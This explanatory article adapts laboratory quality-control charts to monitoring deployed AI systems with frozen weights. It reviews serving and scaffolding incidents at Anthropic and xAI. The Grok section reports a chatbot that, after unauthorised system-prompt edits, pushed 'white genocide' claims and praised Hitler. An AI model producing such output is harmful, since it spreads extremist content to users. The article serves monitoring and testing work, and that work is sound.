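# Continuous quality control for AI systems whose weights are frozen

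## Frozen weights and the laboratory model of quality control

Continuous quality control for an AI system means repeatedly giving it the same test questions while people are using it and comparing the results with an earlier baseline to detect changes in its behaviour. Medical laboratories have done something similar with their instruments since the 1950s. Before a technician reports a patient's blood sugar, the instrument must correctly measure a sample whose blood sugar the laboratory already knows. AI users have reason to do the same, because an AI product's answers can change from one month to the next even though its developer has not retrained it.

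### What stays fixed

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers and a recipe for combining them with a piece of text. The numbers are called weights, which the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines as "numerical parameters within an AI model". During training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. At release, the developer normally stops training, saves the weights to a file and serves customers from copies of that file. The weights are then frozen, so conversations with users do not change them. If a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, other software has saved notes and added them to the new conversation.

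Providers have cited frozen weights when answering customer complaints. In April 2024, some users of Anthropic's Claude 3 thought the model had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all load the same unchanging file and run the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (reposted in full in Willison, 2024). When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, customers suspected it had substituted a cheaper model. Its research manager Ted Sanders replied that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new name (Willison, 2025).

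These statements are about files, but they are easily read as promises about behaviour, and the companies' documentation has encouraged that reading. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its developer page for that model, OpenAI offers snapshots (versions under a fixed name) "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". In a 2025 edition of its *Models overview*, Anthropic told developers that snapshots with the same date do not change and that they could rely on stable performance.

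The reasoning behind such promises holds for the model alone, which is a mathematical function and so gives the same output for the same input, but customers never query the model by itself. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood in November 2026, still guarantees that the weights behind a given name are fixed. It now acknowledges, however, that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, and that such updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Anthropic also tells customers that if a previously stable model starts to act differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. The company does not quantify "minor", and providers have since had to explain incidents that users would not have called minor.

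Providers don't promise frozen weights for every model name. OpenAI regularly points the name "chat-latest" at a newer model, most recently on 24 November 2026 according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Test results under such a name will mix the effects of model changes with those of everything else, so routine testing should start from a pinned version wherever the provider sells one.

### The deployed system

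Customers query an AI system, of which the model is only one part. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found that most of them distinguish "model" from "system" poorly or not at all. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

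For quality control, it helps to divide the components other than the weights into the serving stack and the scaffolding. The serving stack is the hardware, numerical code, routing and sampling settings that turn weights and a prompt into an answer. Scaffolding, which engineers also call the harness, is what a product adds around the model, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see), tools, memory, document retrieval, effort settings and the handling of long conversations. The weights, serving stack and scaffolding together make up the deployed system, which is what people use.

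Freezing the weights fixes only one part of the process that answers a user's question. When a user types a question, the scaffolding adds the system prompt and perhaps some stored notes and a retrieved document. A router picks a server, whose chips run the combined text through the weights, rounding as they go, and produce a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The system draws one fragment according to its sampling settings, then repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. A safety classifier may still block the answer. Staff can change any other part of this process without altering the weights file.

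Developers sometimes deliberately change a model's system prompt and announce it. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. At least one court has also distinguished between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, which ended in convictions over obscene output. The court held the app's developers responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the material.

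A formula makes the point compactly. Let *x* be a message, *y* the answer and *g*(*x*, *y*) the score that a grader gives the answer. Average behaviour in week *t* is then

$$B_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\, \theta,\, s_t,\, c_t)}\,[\,g(x,y)\,]$$

where *D* is the mix of messages that users send, θ the weights, *s* the serving stack and *c* the scaffolding. Only θ and the grader lack the subscript *t*, and the grader lacks it only if someone takes care to keep it constant. A provider that freezes θ has therefore pinned down one of several things on which *B* depends. The formula also suggests a remedy. If a tester replaces the changing mix *D* with a fixed set of questions and keeps the grader constant, then a movement in the average that is too big for chance must come from *s* or *c*.

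### A laboratory's day

A laboratory cannot tell that a result is wrong by looking at it, the way a factory inspector can see that a bolt is bent. It therefore checks the instrument with a sample whose usual values it already knows. Westgard, in *QC*, gives the example of the value 247, which nobody can judge on its own. If the instrument got 247 from a sample that has many times before given values between 240 and 260, the instrument is probably working, and the patient results from the same run are probably correct too, an inference that the rest of the method refines.

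The sample with the known value is called the control material. It is usually a body fluid, such as serum, that a supplier has freeze-dried or frozen to preserve it. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, advise laboratories to buy enough of one batch to last at least a year if they can. They recommend at least two concentrations for most tests, ideally with one near the level at which a doctor's decision would change. The material should also react to a fault as a patient's sample would, a property called commutability.

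Next the laboratory needs a baseline. Staff measure the control at least 20 times, on different days, while the instrument is running well. From those *n* values they work out the mean and the standard deviation, which expresses the usual scatter around it:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

The supplier prints target values on the package insert, but Gruber and colleagues accept these only as a guide, partly because two instruments of the same make can differ in both mean and scatter. They also advise refining the estimate of the standard deviation as results come in, which is sensible because an estimate from only 20 normally distributed values has a standard error of about 16%.

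Suppose the mean is 250 and the standard deviation is 5. The laboratory draws a Levey-Jennings chart: days along the bottom, measured values up the side, a horizontal line at 250, and further lines at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it. Each morning, before any patient samples, a technician measures the control and adds a point. A reading of 247 is 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, which is unremarkable. A reading of 262 is 2.4 above, which is a little unusual, but an instrument that is working properly gives a reading more than two standard deviations from the mean on about one day in twenty. A reading of 268 is 3.6 above, and chance alone puts a point beyond the three-deviation lines only about three times in a thousand. Laboratories use a set of statistical rules, the Westgard rules, to decide which patterns of points count as an alarm.

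Staff then release the patient results if the control is in order and hold them if it isn't. When a control fails, Gruber and colleagues recommend that staff first measure a fresh vial, since the old one may have evaporated or spoiled. If the fresh vial confirms the problem, staff stop reporting results, look for the cause (such as a calibration that has slipped, a worn electrode or a bad pack of reagent), correct it and run the control again. They also recheck results that doctors have already received by retesting stored patient samples in batches of ten, working backward until a whole batch needs no correction.

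Daily checks compare an instrument with its own history, so an instrument that was already wrong when the laboratory took its baseline will keep passing them. An outside body therefore periodically sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results, which is usually called external quality assessment or proficiency testing.

### Where the method came from

The control chart was used in manufacturing before it was used in medicine. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, found that repeatedly adjusting a manufacturing process to correct each departure from the average could make the product more variable. The company asked a physicist, Walter Shewhart, to work out when to intervene and when to leave the process alone. He developed the control chart in 1924, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart,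 Walter Andrew* (2008). Shewhart separated chance causes, which produce a process's normal scatter, from assignable causes, which somebody can find and remove. He set the action limits at three standard deviations because, in his experience, that roughly balanced the cost of looking for faults that didn't exist against the cost of missing real ones. A team that rewrites its AI system's prompt after every disappointing answer may likewise be adding variation.

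In 1947 two Americans, Belk and Sunderman, had around 60 clinical laboratories analyse the same solutions for nine substances. On average, only 35% of the results were satisfactory and 15% were gross errors, according to Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022) in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*. Three years later the pathologists Levey and Jennings brought Shewhart's charts into the clinical laboratory. They used duplicate measurements of a patient's sample, so the averages varied because patients differ. In 1952 Henry and Segalove removed this variation by pooling patient samples into one stable control and plotting single values. According to Westgard (2011) in *QC Past, Present and Future*, their version is the one now called the "Levey-Jennings chart".

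By the 1970s an automated analyser could run 20 different tests on each sample, and with limits at two standard deviations, at least one test nearly always raised a false alarm. James Westgard, who had worked with those machines, studied industrial practice during a sabbatical in Uppsala. In 1981 he and his colleagues published the combination of rules now named after him.

Laboratories make far fewer analytical errors than they did decades ago. In *Internal quality control and external quality assurance*, Plebani (2022) attributes the improvement partly to internal and external control, along with automation and better instruments, but does not estimate how much control contributed. This record is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the method, though it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

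### Raymond's proposal

Caitlin Raymond, who teaches pathology and laboratory medicine at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued for applying laboratory quality control to AI in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?*, an opinion article published in The Pathologist in April 2026. Raymond (2026) argues that hospitals misclassify clinical AI by treating it as an information technology project, like a new module for the electronic medical record, and leaving it to the IT department and the vendor contract. A medical record is a database, and when it breaks, people usually notice an empty field or a missing report. But when an AI tool flags a patient as likely to develop sepsis, the output is a claim about that patient, so the tool belongs with diagnostic instruments.

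Hospitals already do this kind of quality control on laboratory analysers. They validate an analyser before it goes live, run controls every morning, set limits for action in advance, revalidate when the reagent lot changes and take the machine out of service when it malfunctions. Raymond wants the same for AI, with someone named as accountable when a tool underperforms. She says most health systems have nothing like this.

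She also identifies a limit to the comparison. A faulty analyser returns a number that a doctor can question, retest or compare with the patient's other findings, whereas a faulty AI can return a wrong answer that is fluent, confident and well organised, and more persuasive because it is coherent. Raymond finds no exact laboratory equivalent for this and concludes that AI needs more oversight than an analyser does.

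It seems that a fluent answer can persuade the doctor who reads it even when it is wrong. Fluency matters less for a control, because whoever wrote the control item already knows the correct result. A numerical result, such as Westgard's 247, gives no outward sign of error either. Fluency does cause difficulty in scoring. An analyser's output is already a number that can go on a chart, but a person or program has to convert prose into a score, and a grader, particularly a language model, might be misled by good style.

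A larger problem is that Raymond's main example does not fit her analogy. She likens "model drift" to the calibration drift of an analyser, but the causes she lists are changes in coding practices, in how ill the patients are and in clinical workflows. These are input shifts, which leave the tool itself unchanged. A morning control cannot detect them because its input is the same every day by design. The true counterpart of calibration drift is a change in the serving stack or the scaffolding. The laboratory's routine suits such changes better than it suits Raymond's own cases, but she does not discuss them. She also describes laboratory practice somewhat too favourably. Gruber and colleagues cite surveys in which everyday practice lags well behind the textbook, and remark that laboratories quote the Westgard rules far more often than they apply them.

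### Canary evaluation

Canary evaluation is the closest thing AI operators have to a laboratory's morning control. A team runs a small set of control items, each with a known correct answer or a known distribution of scores, on the deployed system on a schedule. Suppose there are 100 items, and the system averaged 87 correct over 20 baseline runs, with a standard deviation of 2. If it gets 80 right this morning, the result is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the team should find out why before more users depend on the system.

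From here on, "canary" refers to the routine running of control items. The word has two other meanings in the same field, which causes confusion. In a canary release, engineers send a new version of some software to a small share of users first and watch for trouble before everyone gets it. This guards against changes the engineers know they are making, while canary evaluation is also meant to catch other changes, including those a provider never announced to its customers. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test developers put into their files so that AI developers can filter those files out of training data, or find out later that they failed to.

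The case for continuous quality control is that an AI system's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, so people who depend on that behaviour have to keep measuring it. If changes around the weights never amount to more than Anthropic's "minor differences", daily measurement is mostly a waste of money. If the changes are large but tend not to affect the answers to any small set of questions, the measurements will miss them, and people who ought to be worried will feel reassured. Belk and Sunderman's figures showed laboratories that their problem was big enough to justify routine checks. For AI systems, the corresponding evidence has to come from cases in which the answers changed although the weights did not.

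## How serving software and scaffolding change behaviour

The earlier formula for average behaviour, *B*, becomes one for expected quality at time *t* if the standard of a good answer, *u*, replaces the grader's score:

$$Q(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\, s_t,\, v_t;\, W)}\,[\,u_t(x,y)\,]$$

From here on, *W* means the frozen weights, *v* the serving stack and *s* the scaffolding. The letters *x*, *y* and *D* still mean the input, the answer and the mix of inputs.

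*D* and *u* can move without anyone touching the software, for instance when a new group of users arrives or a change in the law makes last year's correct answer wrong, and fixed control items cannot detect either kind of change. The provider's own staff change *v* and *s*, and those changes rarely reach every user at once. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests and lowers the quality of those answers by δ on average, then

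$$\Delta Q = -q\,\delta$$

Users who get the bad answers will complain about a fault that ruins one answer in a hundred, but that fault can lower average quality no more than one that makes every answer slightly worse.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same request often produces different answers on shared services. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

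Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which it rounds to 1240. A model performs a huge number of such sums for every token.

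He found that the order of addition changes because servers gather requests into batches, and the numerical routines divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. *LLM-42* (2026) also describes how the same request can share a batch with different requests on each run, which changes the order of addition. Engineers have often blamed parallel processing instead, since the many cores of a chip may finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but he found that this has almost nothing to do with it. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers, but no user controls what the others send.

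A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place it can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then continues from a different word, and the two answers diverge. Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences arose later, which suggests that long answers will vary more than short ones.

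Changing the batch does not always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on a smaller Qwen model, run alone and in four different batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer differed from the one the prompt got alone, starting at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128, and in a mixed batch of 128, it stayed the same. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change an answer but not how often it does.

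Hardware also affects a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy and answer length varied between combinations when the computer stored numbers in 16 bits, and the variation nearly vanished at 32 bits. Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size by rewriting the numerical routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two modified versions, although the lab had not put much effort into optimising it.

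Most customers therefore have to accept some variation, which quality control treats as part of the normal scatter that a laboratory measures when it takes its baseline. A tester who raises an alarm whenever an answer differs from yesterday's will get alarms constantly, so the tester has to compare scores or distributions of scores instead. The time of measurement may also matter, because a canary evaluation that always runs at four in the morning would mostly be processed in small batches, while users' afternoon requests are processed in large ones.

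According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice changes. Rounding on its own rarely makes a product noticeably worse, but serving software can also fail outright, as it did at Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

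In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults that overlapped in time and did not involve the weights.

| Fault | Models affected | When it was live | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Some requests went to servers configured for a different purpose |
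| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus; 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code |
| Token selection | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From about 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

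Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle inputs of up to a million tokens, and from 5 August about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them by mistake. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to a wrong server would probably have the next ones go there too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. The problem was much rarer for customers who used the model through other companies' clouds, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

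The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Anthropic reverted the setting on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The token-selection fault had a longer history. To choose a token, the software draws from only the most probable ones, typically those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. The model calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU's processors work natively in 32 bits. The compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps then gave different results for which token was the most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had put in a workaround in December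 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and switching debugging tools on or off could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

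The company said in the postmortem that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". That statement covers only deliberate reductions. Batch size depends on load, so a fault that occurs only at certain batch sizes will probably come and go with traffic.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token does not always spoil the final answer. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which made the reports look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously "on true production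 systems". An evaluation on a separate copy of the system cannot detect misrouting among the servers that customers use.

The misrouting would have been hard to detect even there. The 100-item canary evaluation described earlier averages 87 correct, with a standard deviation of 2. If misrouted answers were correct 10 percentage points less often, the formula for Δ*Q* gives an expected drop of 0.08 items when 0.8% of requests are affected. In the worst hour, with 16% affected, the expected drop is 1.6 items, which is still less than one standard deviation. Sticky routing makes detection even harder if the whole set runs as one session, because even in that hour the run would have had roughly an 84% chance of never reaching a faulty server.

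Users noticed the faults first. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped isolate the faults. The postmortem describes three hardware platforms, each needing its own optimisations, although Jason Clinton had described the servers as identical in 2024. Willison, the blogger who had reposted Clinton's statement, wrote that he had not appreciated how much complexity the different platforms added.

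### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of 2025 were in the serving stack. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic received another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code, and traced them to the scaffolding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that the company made in March and April. These changes also affected two related products, but customers who queried the same models directly through the API saw no difference.

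On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a worthwhile trade-off and announced the change inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

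Anthropic's tests did find a loss from this change, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) nevertheless lists the change among the problems that internal evaluations failed to catch.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit or used a tool. It also temporarily stores text the model has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper, and this store expires after a period of inactivity. Engineers decided that when a user returned after more than an hour away, the program should delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only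 the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Some users' allowances also ran out too fast, probably because the constant deletions kept invalidating the temporary store.

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, tests of small pieces of the program and of the whole, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which testers seldom create. Two unrelated changes also hid it. One was an experiment running only on internal servers. The other, a new way of displaying the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried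 the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to curb the model's tendency to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Staff had tested it for several weeks, and none of their chosen evaluations had shown a loss. During the investigation they removed lines of the prompt one at a time (ablation) and scored each version on a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

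The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both active from 26 March to 7 April. People who worked in short bursts encountered only the lower effort setting, while those who returned to a session after a lunch break encountered the bug as well. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the normal complaints about any product, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem.

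Outsiders with enough records could see that something had changed. InfoQ describes how a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had moved from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This fits Anthropic's explanation fairly well, although the postmortem does not confirm everything in the audit. The audit covered real work, in which people leave sessions idle and resume them. A set of short, fresh questions would never have triggered the reasoning bug, and a tester who sent questions through the API would have missed all three changes.

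### The instructions around Grok

A few sentences in a system prompt can do far more damage than a 3% drop. This happened three times in 2025 with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on the social network X.

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and its cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025).

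Early on 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about a baseball player's salary and HBO's name changes. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

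Less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, an update to the software around Grok accidentally restored old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Through ablations like those Anthropic later used, xAI found the lines responsible, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts. In a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote that the company had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the same model were unaffected.

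If xAI's account is right, the July incident is a very clear example of behaviour changing drastically while the weights stayed fixed. The evidence comes from xAI itself, which had an interest in blaming an update rather than its model, but a fault in the weights would not easily explain why the problem started suddenly after an update and ended when xAI removed it.

Even a simple canary evaluation might have caught the May change, because the unwanted topic appeared in answers to many kinds of questions. The July change would have been harder to catch because Grok was copying the tone of the posts around it, so a control item would have had to include a hostile post.

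Even if a developer publishes the system prompt, an outsider who can see only the prompt and the model's answers cannot tell whether the weights have changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected some other control, possibly further training on xAI's servers, which would mean the weights were not frozen.

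### One name, several models

A product's behaviour can also change when it sends a request to a different model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which are automatic checks for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Decoder reported that this left more than 95% of sessions unaffected.

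If *r* is the chance that the classifiers divert a request, then what a user sees under the name Fable 5 is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = (1 - r_t(x))\,p_{\text{Fable}}(y \mid x) + r_t(x)\,p_{\text{Opus}}(y \mid x)$$

The mixture can change even when both models' weights are frozen, because *r* can vary over time, as the subscript *t* indicates. It is close to 0 for a question about baking and may be close to 1 for one about virology.

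At launch, requests about building advanced AI were handled differently from other requests, but accounts differ on how. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the program would silently use a less capable model for them. Willison (2026), however, quotes the safety document that Anthropic published with the model as saying that Fable 5 would not switch to another model for these requests, but that safeguards would limit its effectiveness invisibly. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that hidden ones had allowed it to release the model quickly.

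The hidden version was much worse for quality control, because a deliberately weakened answer under the model's usual name looks like an ordinary failure. When an answer is labelled as coming from Opus, a tester can record the diversion and score it separately.

Visible switching still complicates the measurements. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (2026), a help page, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results. A control item that uses web search could therefore change models because of a page somebody else wrote. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, so one flagged item can affect every later item in that conversation. Through the API, switching is off unless the customer turns it on. Updates to the classifiers can also change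 behaviour. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's to follow, so for a time the same model could behave differently depending on the platform.

Software may also divide work between models for reasons other than safety. InfoQ reports complaints from users that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect, and that they can see this only in detailed logs. One user pointed out that a person will notice a poor result and correct it, but an automated process may carry the error through several more steps.

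### Are these just software bugs?

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that AI needs a method borrowed from laboratories, because misrouted requests, a faulty compiler and a deletion that runs too often are all software faults, which engineers have been catching with tests for decades. After the 2025 postmortem, the programmer Mike Hearn remarked on "the apparent absence of unit tests" and criticised Anthropic for relying even more on evaluations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

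Hearn's argument is strong for most of the 2025 faults. A program can check the fast method's list of the most probable tokens against the exact list, and can check that each request has reached the right kind of server. These checks take fewer resources than evaluations and identify the cause directly. They could still have missed the token-selection fault, which appeared at some batch sizes and could disappear under debugging, so an engineer would have had to run them under realistic traffic. Ordinary controls would also have helped xAI. A program that compared Grok's live prompt with an approved copy stored elsewhere could have flagged all three changes, including the two made by people who thought they could skip a review.

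Better ordinary testing could have caught the reasoning bug in Claude Code, which is the usual example of a bug that such testing misses. It passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, but a test that left a session idle for an hour, resumed it and counted the remaining blocks of reasoning would have found it. Evidently nobody thought to write one. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, and Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code to read, while Opus 4.6 did not. Ordinary testing may catch more such bugs as AI reviewers improve.

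The objection fails for the brevity instruction. The program inserted the line as intended, so a reviewer had no incorrect code to find. The line's only fault was that it made the answers worse, which nobody could have worked out by reading it. Similarly, a unit test can confirm that the effort setting is "medium", but finding out how much quality is lost at that lower setting requires grading answers. Customers have a further reason to measure behaviour, since they cannot run unit tests on a provider's servers or inspect its routing.

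Grading answers would not have guaranteed detection either. Anthropic graded answers before it released the brevity instruction, and found nothing wrong until it tried a wider set of evaluations. If the full 3% drop had appeared on the 100-item canary evaluation, the average would have fallen from 87 to about 84.4, or 1.3 standard deviations. With an alarm set at two standard deviations below the mean, each morning's run would have had about a 24% chance of triggering it. A team testing daily would have had about a two-in-three chance of at least one alarm in the four days before Anthropic withdrew the instruction. If the items had been like those in Anthropic's original evaluations, which showed no drop, running them every hour would not have helped.

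## Choosing, grading and replacing control items

Anthropic's choice of questions determined whether it saw the harm done by the brevity instruction. Laboratories have well-tested rules for choosing control material, and most also apply to control items. The main addition is the grader, which a blood analyser doesn't need and which can itself go wrong.

### What makes a control usable

Control items have to be stable. The correct answer to a question can change even when its text doesn't, as with a question about the current tax rate. The results of a web search or database query can also change, so a team should store fixed copies of the files and pages that such items depend on.

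The material also has to be homogeneous, meaning every vial in a batch contains the same thing. For control items, this means sending the same wording, attachments and settings on every run, and opening a new session each time unless the item is about old sessions. If a team rotates through several sets to save money, the sets have to be equally difficult.

Laboratories test control samples at more than one concentration because an instrument can be accurate in one part of its range and wrong in another. Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, advise covering values found in both healthy and diseased patients. A set of control items likewise needs easy, medium and hard questions. For refusals, some items should fall just on either side of the line between requests the system should answer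 and requests it should turn down, which is the counterpart of a doctor's decision limit.

Someone has to write down the correct answer to each control item before the first run. The team then measures how often the system gets the item right while everything is working.

For laboratory tests, Gruber and colleagues prefer third-party controls, because a manufacturer's own control may resemble the material that calibrates the instrument and so fail to reveal some errors. An AI team creates the same problem if it tunes its system prompt on its control items. The prompt will then suit those items better than others, and their scores may stay steady while other answers get worse.

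### Which behaviours to cover

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen set of tests for factual accuracy, policy, privacy and bias, including past failures. Graders look for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and ignore changes in wording. The set runs whenever somebody changes the model, prompts, retrieval method or documents. A team also has to run it on a schedule to catch unannounced changes.

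For a system that uses tools, a reasonable set would cover at least these six behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example of a control item | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Find the total on a stored invoice | The right number |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Ask for help breaking into a neighbour's email | No usable help |
| Needless refusal | Ask how to kill a frozen computer process | A normal, useful answer |
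| Honesty about failed work | Ask for a summary of a file that doesn't exist | The answer reports that the file is missing |
| Respect for tool permissions | Set a task that would be quicker with a forbidden folder | The log shows no attempt to open the folder |
| Long or resumed sessions | Agree on a design, wait over an hour, then ask for the reasons | The reasons match the earlier discussion |

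The two kinds of refusal item should be used together. If a provider tightens a safety classifier, the system will still refuse the harmful requests, so that score won't change, but it may begin to refuse harmless ones too. Resumed sessions are slow to test, but only an item that resumes a session would have triggered the reasoning bug in Claude Code. The table leaves out inputs used only to detect a change, since nobody has to grade them.

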